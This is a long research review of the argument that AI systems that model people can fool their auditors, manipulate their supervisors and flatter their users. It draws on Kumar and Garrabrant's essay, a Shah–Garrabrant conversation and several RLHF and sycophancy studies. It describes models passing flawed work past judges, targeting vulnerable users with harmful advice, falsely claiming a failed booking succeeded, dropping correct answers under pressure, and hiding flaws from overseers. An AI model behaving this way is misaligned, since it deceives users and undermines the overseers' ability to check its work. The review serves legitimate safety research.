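A system that can predict how people will check its work can also predict what they will miss. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives this as the first of six reasons to be cautious about human models in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. The essay went against most practical proposals for safe AGI, which gave the system a human model from the start by having it learn what people want from their choices, statements or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider their arguments decisive, and some need much stronger assumptions than others.

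### Judges the system knows too well

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs public transport for a new city. Its builders think it is safe but aren't certain, so they first run it in isolation on data about invented cities, including some very odd ones. It produces sensible-looking plans, with arguments and measurements to support them. The builders must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

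People who review an AI's plan can only judge whether it looks good to them, not whether it is good. If the AI has no model of people, it can't aim to look good, so when its plan looks good, that is fairly strong evidence that it is good. An AI that can predict what reviewers will approve can also win their approval with a bad plan, and it will tend to do so if bad plans that look good are easier to come up with than good ones.

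As an invented example, suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and the judges approve 90 of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the judges, 5% of its bad designs look good to them by chance. That share rises to 60% if the system knows the judges well.

| | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Chance that an approved design is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
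| System doesn't know its judges | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| System knows its judges | 90 | 540 | 14% |

When the system knows its judges, a design that one judge approves is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random, which would be good 10% of the time. Adding a second judge wouldn't help much, even if the second judge's mistakes were as common as the first's and unrelated to them. A design that both approve would be good only 20% of the time, compared with 97% when the system doesn't know its judges.

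Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. If students study the subject, their marks are a fair measure of what they know. If they study past papers instead, the marks measure how good they are at passing exams, and a very high mark becomes a less reliable sign that they know the subject.

An AI that doesn't model people can still end up fooling its judges. When judges reject a flawed plan, the engineers change the system and try again, and the version that finally passes may still have flaws that the judges can't see. But this process is slow, because each attempt has to go through a real audit. An AI with a good model of its judges could test thousands of drafts on that model before showing anyone a plan.

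Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper on kinds of AI harm, accepted that making audits less independent adds to the danger. But he thought this mattered far less than whether the system was trying to do the right thing. To illustrate this with the invented example, suppose that learning about people also makes the system produce good designs more often. If 57% of its designs were good instead of 10%, an approved design would be as likely to be good as one from the system that didn't know its judges, even though 60% of the bad designs still looked good. If 80% were good, an approved design would be good 86% of the time.

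Shah also pointed out that a system whose plans satisfy people must know something about what people want. In the transport example, a designer who knows nothing about passengers might put the station entrance at the top of a long staircase. Knowing that passengers dislike stairs makes the plan better. But if the designer also knows that the judges never read the appendix on maintenance costs, it becomes easier to hide a bad plan from them. The audit argument is about knowing what judges overlook, but a system that learns from human approval is likely to pick up both kinds of knowledge.

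### When the builders make a mistake

Programs contain bugs, and the builders of the first AGI might also misunderstand their own design. Kumar and Garrabrant would therefore like safety to extend to any system the builders could plausibly produce by mistake. They think mistakes are more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about human preferences, because its faulty behaviour can depend on those preferences.

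Kumar and Garrabrant's simplest example is a sign error, where a plus in the system's goal becomes a minus. Suppose the builders intend to give an AGI a limited task but make a mistake that leaves it pursuing some goal without limit. If the goal is to solve puzzles, the sign error makes the system try to keep puzzles unsolved. If the goal is human happiness, the same error makes it look for whatever would make people most miserable. The AGI with the puzzle goal might still kill everyone who got in its way, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. They conclude that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, whatever the overall risk of catastrophe.

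Yudkowsky (2017) made much of this argument earlier, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* on the reference site Arbital. He uses V for a function that scores every outcome exactly according to our true values. An AGI that maximises V differs by only a minus sign from one that maximises −V, which would bring about something worse than death. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is equally close to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky suspects we can't do much better than this with the risk of extinction, because any AGI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. But few goals lead to fates worse than death. A system would have to single them out, so its builders can keep it further from them by withholding the information it would need to do so.

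Yudkowsky also considers giving the system a decoy. The builders could add a rule that the worst thing in the universe is a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless string of characters. If the sign of the system's utility function flipped, it would then cover the universe in this paper rather than cause human suffering. But a working system would realise that the paper is a danger only because of the rule, and would leave the rule out of any successor it built. He prefers to give early AGIs limited tasks and to label death and everything worse simply as "bad".

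Two commenters on Arbital saw problems with this. One pointed out that a system that can't tell death from something worse would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, the system has to compare that with being in pain.

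Shah rejected the flipped-sign argument's assumption that engineers build a general-purpose optimiser, insert a mathematical description of its goal, and can never correct it afterwards. Language models have no separate part that holds a formula for human values. Training on human approval does use a score, and reversing it would push a model towards the answers people like least, but developers would probably notice after reading a few of its answers. A flipped sign is more worrying in a system that becomes very powerful before anyone has looked at what it does.

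The essay's third argument, about manipulation, needs fewer assumptions, and Shah agreed with it. An AGI with the wrong aims might try to break into a secure computer, hide what it was doing or get its supervisors to leave it alone. Kumar and Garrabrant note that this is much easier with a good psychological model, which helps the system predict what mistakes its supervisors will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it tries. The system needs only an aim that its supervisors would oppose and enough knowledge of them to get around their opposition, as with the robot that tells the old man he has taken his pills. It doesn't need a complete description of human values or a flipped sign.

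Threats are a danger even when the system has the right values. If an AGI cares about people, then anyone who wants something from it can threaten to hurt them. A burglar could get the old man's robot to open the door by threatening the man, but this wouldn't work on a robot that cared only about clean cups. Shah replied that a successfully aligned system will always have this weakness, but that he would still much prefer it to one that doesn't care about people.

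Someone replied that a system might share our values but have a poor policy for dealing with threats, and that a good design should stop one fault from causing a much worse one. Shah would also call this a failure of alignment, since people would presumably want the system to consult them before it gave up anything important. His answer is reasonable, but it doesn't make the fault less likely. The threats argument is weaker than the manipulation argument, mainly because it also requires an outsider who can credibly threaten what a powerful AGI cares about, and an AGI that gives in.

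### Minds inside the model

The other two arguments depend more on the idea that modelling people could lead a system to simulate something like a person. Suppose an AGI tests a thousand ways of telling the old man that his daughter has been in an accident, using a very detailed model of him to predict his reaction. If the model shares whatever makes his grief matter morally, the system has caused such grief a thousand times to spare him some of his own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime".

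This could happen only if a computation can suffer and the prediction is detailed enough to produce one that does, and neither is certain. People often predict one another's grief without re-creating it in full, and a model that only predicts whether someone would answer yes or no may need even less detail. Shah thought mind crime mattered less if one expects alignment to succeed, because people would then presumably stop it fairly quickly. He was comparing it with everything else that could happen over the very long term. A short period of mind crime may matter little in that comparison, though it could still involve a great many simulated beings.

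The last argument is that modelling people could produce unexpected agents, which are parts of a system that pursue aims of their own. People choose actions for their consequences, so a search for a program that predicts them well may find one that chooses actions in the same way. Its aims might not be what the builders wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely. Shah also thought the effect would be small, and wasn't convinced that predicting human preferences had to increase the risk at all. A system could also develop an internal planner by learning a difficult task unrelated to people.

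### Telling modelling from manipulation

In a recorded conversation with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant gave what he then considered his strongest reason for avoiding human models, which the essay had left out. The essay had described modelling people as "close" to manipulating them, which readers could easily take to mean that a system that models people is likely to start manipulating them. Garrabrant still believed this, but he had become more worried that someone looking inside the system might be unable to tell which of the two it was doing.

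Suppose an AGI is designing a transistor, and its overseers have a tool that detects when it is reasoning about people. Any such reasoning would be suspicious, so they could stop the system and investigate. The same tool would be useless on a system that negotiates with suppliers, because that job requires constant reasoning about people. If the system works out that a supplier is worried about being paid late, it might use that to offer faster payment or to frighten the supplier into a bad deal. The overseers would have to understand how the system was going to use what it had worked out.

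Garrabrant guessed that, after perhaps 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to tell a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. He saw no hope that they could learn to tell a system that was trying to manipulate them from one that was legitimately using its knowledge of people to do its job. But he thought they could avoid having to separate all good behaviour from all bad by allowing only a much smaller range, as long as it excluded everything dangerous and was still useful enough to get the world through the most dangerous period. Forbidding a system to think about people at all would rule out a great deal of harmless reasoning, but it might give overseers a rule they could enforce.

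Kumar and Garrabrant's essay made the line look harder to draw because it described the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Almost anything people build, even a set of abstract puzzles, carries some information about them. In the conversation, Garrabrant said he didn't want to use mutual information itself as the test, partly because nobody could calculate it for a large system. He thought the right concept might not exist yet.

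Garrabrant offered a rough comparison with credit scoring. A lender that doesn't want its program to discriminate can check whether anyone could work out an applicant's race from the program's internal activity, and then train the program to remove that information. Garrabrant wanted a similar but much better method for information about people in general. Such a check could fail because overseers would have to recognise thoughts about people in whatever form they took in an unfamiliar system, whereas the lender knows which fact to look for.

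It is also unclear whether people are the right thing to forbid a system from modelling. In the discussion that followed, a participant suggested that a system that could reason about agents, meaning anything that pursues goals, might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that a system thinking about agents in general was already frightening, though less so than one thinking about people. Shah said that anyone who wanted to exclude the reasoning a system would need to turn on its makers should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. But a system might have to reason about agents to do anything very powerful, even in physics. Garrabrant didn't know whether this was true, but recognised that it would ruin many plans, including this one, if it was.

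### What supervision teaches a system

Garrabrant's worry extended beyond systems that work with people to methods that use human judgement in training to make AI safe. One of these is iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to break a hard question into easier ones, and a new version of the system learns to give the combined answer by itself. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who has won. A system could learn about people from either method even if all the questions were about physics.

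Shah suggested rating systems from 0 to 10 for how much they model people, instead of dividing them into those that do and those that don't. He thought a system's rating depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on who gives it feedback. A system that learns to design better transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if a person marks its work. A system for sales or marketing has to learn about people however its developers train it. Shah therefore favoured steering AI towards work like science and manufacturing, but saw no conflict between that and amplification or debate.

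Garrabrant replied that people in these methods judge how the system reached its final answer as well as the answer itself. A computer simulation can measure whether a transistor works without the result depending on anyone's psychology. But if a person reads each step of the system's reasoning and rewards the steps that seem sensible, the rewards also contain information about what that person finds convincing or fails to question.

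Shah conceded this. Nobody has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of people, he said, so feedback on reasoning will inevitably put information about people into the system. He hadn't appreciated the point before, and admitted that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim than he could now defend. For a physics system, he said, such feedback might multiply the information about people by ten, while for a sales system it might add 1%. (He made up the ten on the spot.)

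Even with these figures, Shah's original claim that the task matters more holds for the quantity of information. Suppose a physics task teaches a system one unit of information about people, and a sales task teaches it 1,000. Feedback that makes the physics system's total ten times as large adds nine units, and a 1% increase for the sales system adds ten, so the feedback contributes about the same amount to each. The supervised physics system would still have only about a hundredth as much information about people as an unsupervised sales system. But those nine units are mostly about how to satisfy a supervisor, which is what a system would need to pass an audit it should fail. Garrabrant thought that feedback on reasoning could bring a system closer to manipulation even if it added little information.

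The developers could avoid this by rewarding results alone, but then nothing in the training would favour reasoning that people can follow. The system would have to discover how to think by trial and error, somewhat as evolution did, and might end up thinking in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted that this danger was real and perhaps the larger of the two. He thought the two risks were different in kind and wanted researchers to work on both, partly because so few were looking for ways to do without human models. Shah still wouldn't have put resources into that search. He thought a plan that avoided human models was very unlikely to work, mostly because such systems would be so limited in what they could do, and he expected better oversight to achieve more.

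### How far to trust oversight

A second set of invented numbers shows why they could agree on so much and still recommend different things. Suppose 10% of AGIs that model people would try to manipulate their overseers, and 4% of those trained without human models, and rewarded only for results, would go badly wrong in some other way that nobody catches. If overseers catch nine in ten of the manipulators, 1% of the systems that model people are manipulators that go uncaught, and human models are the safer choice. If overseers catch three in ten, that figure rises to 7%, and it is safer to do without human models. The two choices are equally risky when overseers catch six in ten.

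Shah expected oversight to be good. In the conversation with Garrabrant, he agreed that it is harder to supervise a system whose proper work resembles manipulation, but he didn't think it was hopeless. Overseers could put the system in situations designed to make it misbehave, look inside it for signs of deception, and examine what it would have done in different circumstances. He also hoped, with many caveats, that a system trained to behave well would usually learn what was intended rather than something dangerous.

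Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about all such methods. He suspected that he and Shah disagreed less about AI safety in general than about whether people can see what a system is doing and why. This would explain why Shah's concession changed his recommendation so little. When supervisors correct a system's reasoning, it may learn something about them. That is a minor drawback if oversight works well, but if it works badly, they may be teaching the system how to get past them.

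In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah says he is confident partly because he finds it strange to suppose that an AI system could deliberately hide information without people noticing. He expects them to see that something is missing and ask why. This is plausible when people have another way to find out. If a system inspects a bridge and leaves a crack out of its report, an engineer who later sees the crack will want to know why. But if nobody else will look at that part of the bridge, the report will seem complete, and a system with a good model of the engineers might predict which parts they never check.

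## Do models trained on human approval learn to exploit their judges?

If Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument is right, a system that learns what its judges approve of should come to look better than it is. Researchers have tested this by training language models on approval and checking whether the models then fool people, or programs standing in for people, more easily. The best-known experiment with human judges had serious faults. There is better evidence that approval training makes models tell users what they want to hear, but it is less clear how much this depends on the models' knowledge of people.

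### Wrong answers that pass

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. People judged work the model produced before and after approval training, on 250 questions per task. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the puzzles, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

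Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so automatic scorers were used instead. One story scorer was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers, and another on chatbot users' preferences. Programs scored a point if they passed the two easiest tests in their set, because the students in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The judges also accepted many more wrong answers, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

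| Task and scorer used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, scorer trained on verdicts about similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, scorer trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. But the trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. One student was certain that a program was correct because it had passed all four of their tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

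### A scorer that hadn't read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but training cut them to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer didn't see the story at all. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the scorer couldn't have recognised it, training could mainly make the arguments sound more convincing.

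They reran the version that used chatbot users' preferences, but gave the full story to both model and scorer, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the scorer, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than one detail of the setup.

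Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions. Their model might still have become better at defending its remaining wrong answers. Whether that would make approval less trustworthy depends on how much the model's accuracy improved. Suppose judges accept 80% of right answers, and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 47% to 70%. The chance that an accepted answer is right then falls from 62% to 52% if accuracy stays at 49%, but rises to 75% if accuracy rises to 72%, even though wrong answers are harder to spot.

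Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check everything. This is a reasonable defence of using a scorer with less information than an expert, but not of hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer questions about it. The human judges could at least look at the text, so the scorer had less information than the people it stood in for.

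The programming result has fewer known problems. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which might itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these limits, so they neither confirmed nor overturned the result. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt this experiment shows how often ordinary training with paid raters produces models that mislead. They consider training on users' own feedback a separate problem.

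### Two users in a hundred

A paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation, and the model knows nothing about them. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has just told the model about their life. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this second case, with other language models playing the users. (Carroll is the same researcher who later helped to criticise the experiment with real judges.)

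In one setting, the model advised simulated users with problems such as gambling or drinking. Some users rewarded it for encouraging the habit, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice. In one conversation, a trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets, and suggested how to avoid being noticed.

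A model earns more reward by treating even so small a minority differently. Out of 100 users, it pleases 98 by giving everyone sound advice, two by encouraging everyone, and all 100 by telling the two groups apart and giving each the response it prefers.

In the main version, notes on each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When the team instead made favourite colour the only difference, with red for susceptible users and blue for the others, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, the model had to rely on the conversation that followed and made more mistakes. In a test of this version where half the users were susceptible, it behaved harmfully towards 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others.

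Obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but it also led to misconduct that was harder to recognise. In a ticket-booking task where the booking tool always failed, the original training had taught the model to claim it had made the booking. With the filter, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

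Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released it.

These results came from small models and simulated people. The booking tool failed every time, and the scripts for susceptible users specified the weakness that the model exploited. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained this way can learn to find and target a minority of users, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support from real people, but that support is now much weaker.

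### An update that OpenAI withdrew

A commercial product soon showed a milder form of the problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

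The company blamed changes to the reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Because the update changed several things at once, the company's own account doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. But it describes a real product with real users, unlike the earlier experiments.

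According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but OpenAI went ahead because users had liked it in trials that compared it with the old version. Those trials measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win, so they were a poor check on whether it had become too eager to please. The testers were a more independent check, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

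After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to reduce sycophancy, and to let more users give feedback. More feedback could help if the company asks whether advice was accurate or turned out well, but extra thumbs-up clicks would add to the signal that caused the sycophancy.

### Why approval training can favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when approval training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that depends on its score r:

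new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If the scorer gives agreement one point and correction none, then with β = 1 the weights are 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreement and 0.7 for correction, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time. Doubling β raises this to 76%. If the scorer gives the point to corrections instead, training with β = 1 reduces agreement to 14%. The result also depends on the untrained model. If it agreed only 1% of the time, rewarding agreement with β = 1 would still leave agreement below 3%.

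The team tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So approval training can also make a model more likely to correct people, if the reward model gives correction higher scores.

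Raters may favour agreement with a mistaken user because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT users do rate answers to their own questions when they click thumbs-up.

Their remedy is to subtract points when the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a one-point penalty cancels the scorer's preference for agreement and keeps the agreement rate at 30%. This prevents training from making the model more sycophantic, but doesn't reduce the sycophancy it started with. Developers would also need to know which beliefs in their training data are false and reliably detect when the model agrees with them. The team cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but has not tested its own version.

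Other remedies address bad rewards more generally. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides most of them into more robust scorers and limits on how far training can move a model, and warns that such limits can also hold back useful learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking partly to models and their evaluators adapting to each other, so developers would have to keep retesting even a robust scorer.

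### How sycophantic are current models?

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested whether models stick to a correct position when a user keeps disagreeing. A language model played the user, who never gave in and produced a new argument on each of up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and half with a request for advice based on a stereotype. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the false claim or the stereotype themselves:

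| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include two to eight cases per model in which the model never gave the correct answer. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human's on 88% of a sample.

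Some of these models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the analysed cases in which such a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position. In a conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained often justified harmful advice as good for the user, but these cases are still hard to attribute to ignorance.

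This test can't show that approval training is to blame. Tang and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo, a small open model, on the stereotypes. The version without later training gave in 8% of the time, and the two trained versions gave in 44% and 62% of the time. However, the first version mostly repeated itself without engaging with the user, so its low figure is weak evidence of firmness.

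It is also unclear whether models are becoming more sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy rose modestly between Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, then returned to about its earlier level with Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

They also tested whether sycophancy distorts people's decisions. About 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing money or giving some away, then chose with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet on average its advice moved people away from that leaning, and it made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. A version told to be more sycophantic moved people away less, but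 they still didn't shift further toward their original leaning than people without a chatbot. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

So even slanted advice can contain enough information to help. The result is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy usually makes decisions more extreme. It is much weaker evidence about the harm that Williams and colleagues simulated, because serious damage to 2% of the 1,500 people might not show up in the average. The tasks were also very different from a conversation with a lonely gambler.

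### Knowing the judge or knowing the test

A model can win approval by learning about the people who judge it or by learning how the test works. The programming experiment is an example of the second, because nobody judged the programs during training and the model earned its reward by passing two easy tests. It could have learned to handle simple inputs without learning anything about students. Its programs then misled the students, who also used simple tests. The automatic score matched a student's verdict almost as well as two students' verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A model that exploits a scorer can therefore mislead people who miss the same errors, but this isn't evidence that the model understands them.

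The favourite-colour experiment is an intermediate case. The model could use the colour to identify which users would reward encouragement, without inferring anything about what they believed or felt. But it still needed some knowledge of what a gambler would find encouraging, which it had presumably learned from human writing.

A more worrying kind of knowledge about tests is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when one is being tested. A system with this ability could behave well only during tests. There is a simpler explanation for the models that passed the sycophancy tests: the tests probably didn't contain the cues that had come to trigger the bad behaviour, so the models could pass without recognising them as tests. To demonstrate evaluation awareness, researchers would have to change only the signs that a test is under way and see whether behaviour changed. Even then, a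 system that recognised an automatic scorer might have learned very little about what a human judge would overlook.

### Separating the reward from the knowledge

To help separate the two explanations, we can compare these results with those Wen and colleagues got when they rewarded the same starting models for correct answers instead of approved ones. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less than under approval training. The models began with the same knowledge of people, so the difference must come from the reward. The formula for sycophancy also supports this conclusion, since it requires only a scorer that prefers agreement and a model that sometimes agrees. On present evidence, rewarding approval is the more direct cause, and knowledge of people may determine how well a model can exploit that reward.

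None of these studies kept the approval reward fixed while varying the information the model received about its judges. Researchers could do this by using programmers with known blind spots as reviewers, such as one who never tests an empty list and another who never tries very large numbers. One copy of a model would receive accurate notes about each program's reviewer, and another would receive notes about a randomly chosen reviewer. Both would be rewarded for the reviewers' approval. Two more copies would receive the same kinds of notes but be rewarded for passing a thorough set of hidden tests. Researchers would then measure how often reviewers accepted each copy's incorrect programs.

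If accurate notes about the judges helped wrong programs get accepted only under approval training, then either changing the reward or withholding the notes would help. If the notes made no difference under either reward, keeping information about judges from a model would give little protection. The case for avoiding human models would be strongest if accurate notes helped wrong programs get accepted even when the model had been rewarded for correctness. The experiment would test only the effect of knowledge about particular judges. Testing the effect of knowledge about people in general would require training models with and without most human writing, and those models would differ in many other ways.

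## Does understanding people make models more persuasive or deceptive?

A language model with theory of mind could use it to help people or to deceive them. In recent experiments, models persuaded people more effectively than expert humans did, but most of that advantage seems to come from how much the models can say in a few minutes. Knowing about the person they are talking to seems to matter much less.

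### Answering questions about minds

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. Most adults expect her to look in the basket when she comes back, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Very young children tend to say she will look in the box, as though Sally knew what they know.

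*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on some standard tests, including tests of false beliefs and irony. Critics had already shown that small changes to false-belief stories could make earlier models fail. If the basket and the box are clear glass, for instance, Sally can see the marble when she returns and will go to the box. A model that has only learned how these stories usually end would still say the basket. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) concludes that models match people on specific tests but are not yet reliable. It also describes experiments in which researchers read a character's beliefs from a model's internal activity and changed the model's answers by altering that activity. This is some evidence that models do more than match new stories to old ones.

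Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including choices between gambles. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It could help psychologists try out an experiment before recruiting anyone. A company might want to try out sales pitches in the same way, though choices in a laboratory game may be a poor guide to what customers will buy.

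### Acting on the answers

Getting Sally to look somewhere else is harder than predicting where she will look, because it requires finding out what she believes and wants, then deciding what to tell her. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a game called MindGames.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, while the target is missing four. The persuader can't lie but can choose what to reveal. Revealing everything loses the game, because the target would then prefer a different proposal. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and hold back two others.

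In one example, the proposals are about AI policy, and the target likes fast development, safety and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and increases public trust, the target chooses B instead.

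Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of revealing both necessary facts, given that the harmful ones stayed hidden. With six random facts, the product is 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%, which is the best a random persuader can do. With 20 facts it falls to 0.6%, so revealing more facts doesn't help against this target.

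The target was a program that truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but gave no information unless asked. In one version of the game, the persuader could see this information from the start, and in the other had to ask for it. Moore and colleagues collected about 200 games of each version from 124 people. The people won 22% of games when they could see the information and 29% when they had to ask for it. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, won 78% when it could see the information but did no better than chance when it had to ask.

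The team later tested o3, a newer OpenAI model, and reported the results in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The model was good at using a description of the target's mind but poor at obtaining one, winning 65% of games when the target's mind was visible and 6% when it was hidden. In the hidden version, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

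This doesn't prove that o3 lacked an understanding of minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it may have struggled to plan over several steps, or to deal with a target much less forthcoming than a person. OpenAI has released far more capable models since o3, and they may do better.

### What an assistant could do with this ability

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes possible benefits and risks of assistants understanding people. Someone who types "Help me file my tax return" might want an accountant, help filling in the form, or just an explanation of how tax returns work. If the model can infer which, the user doesn't need to explain. But if the model can also send emails, it might mistake a complaint about the user's boss for a wish to resign, and send a resignation letter.

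Street finds a similar pairing in other uses:

| What the model infers | Possible benefit | Paired risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much a user already knows | An explanation at the right level | Worse answers for people who seem less knowledgeable, or omissions that mislead them |
| How a user feels | More sympathetic replies, for example in elderly care | Users reveal too much or come to depend on the system |
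| What each member of a group wants | Help in settling disagreements | Influence over the group based on guesses that nobody has confirmed |
| What the other side in a negotiation will accept | Better terms for the user | An unfair advantage over people without such an assistant, and a tool for scammers |
| What a user intends | Refusing to help someone who means harm | Copying the human habit of assuming that bad outcomes were intentional |

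Some of these risks, such as the mistaken resignation letter, come from wrong inferences and should shrink as models improve. Others grow as models become more accurate. In simulated negotiations that Street cites, programs scored higher when they could handle longer chains of beliefs, such as "I think you believe that she knows", which is a chain of three. The advantage continued up to chains of five, about as far as most people can follow. A program that handled longer chains might use reasoning its own user couldn't check.

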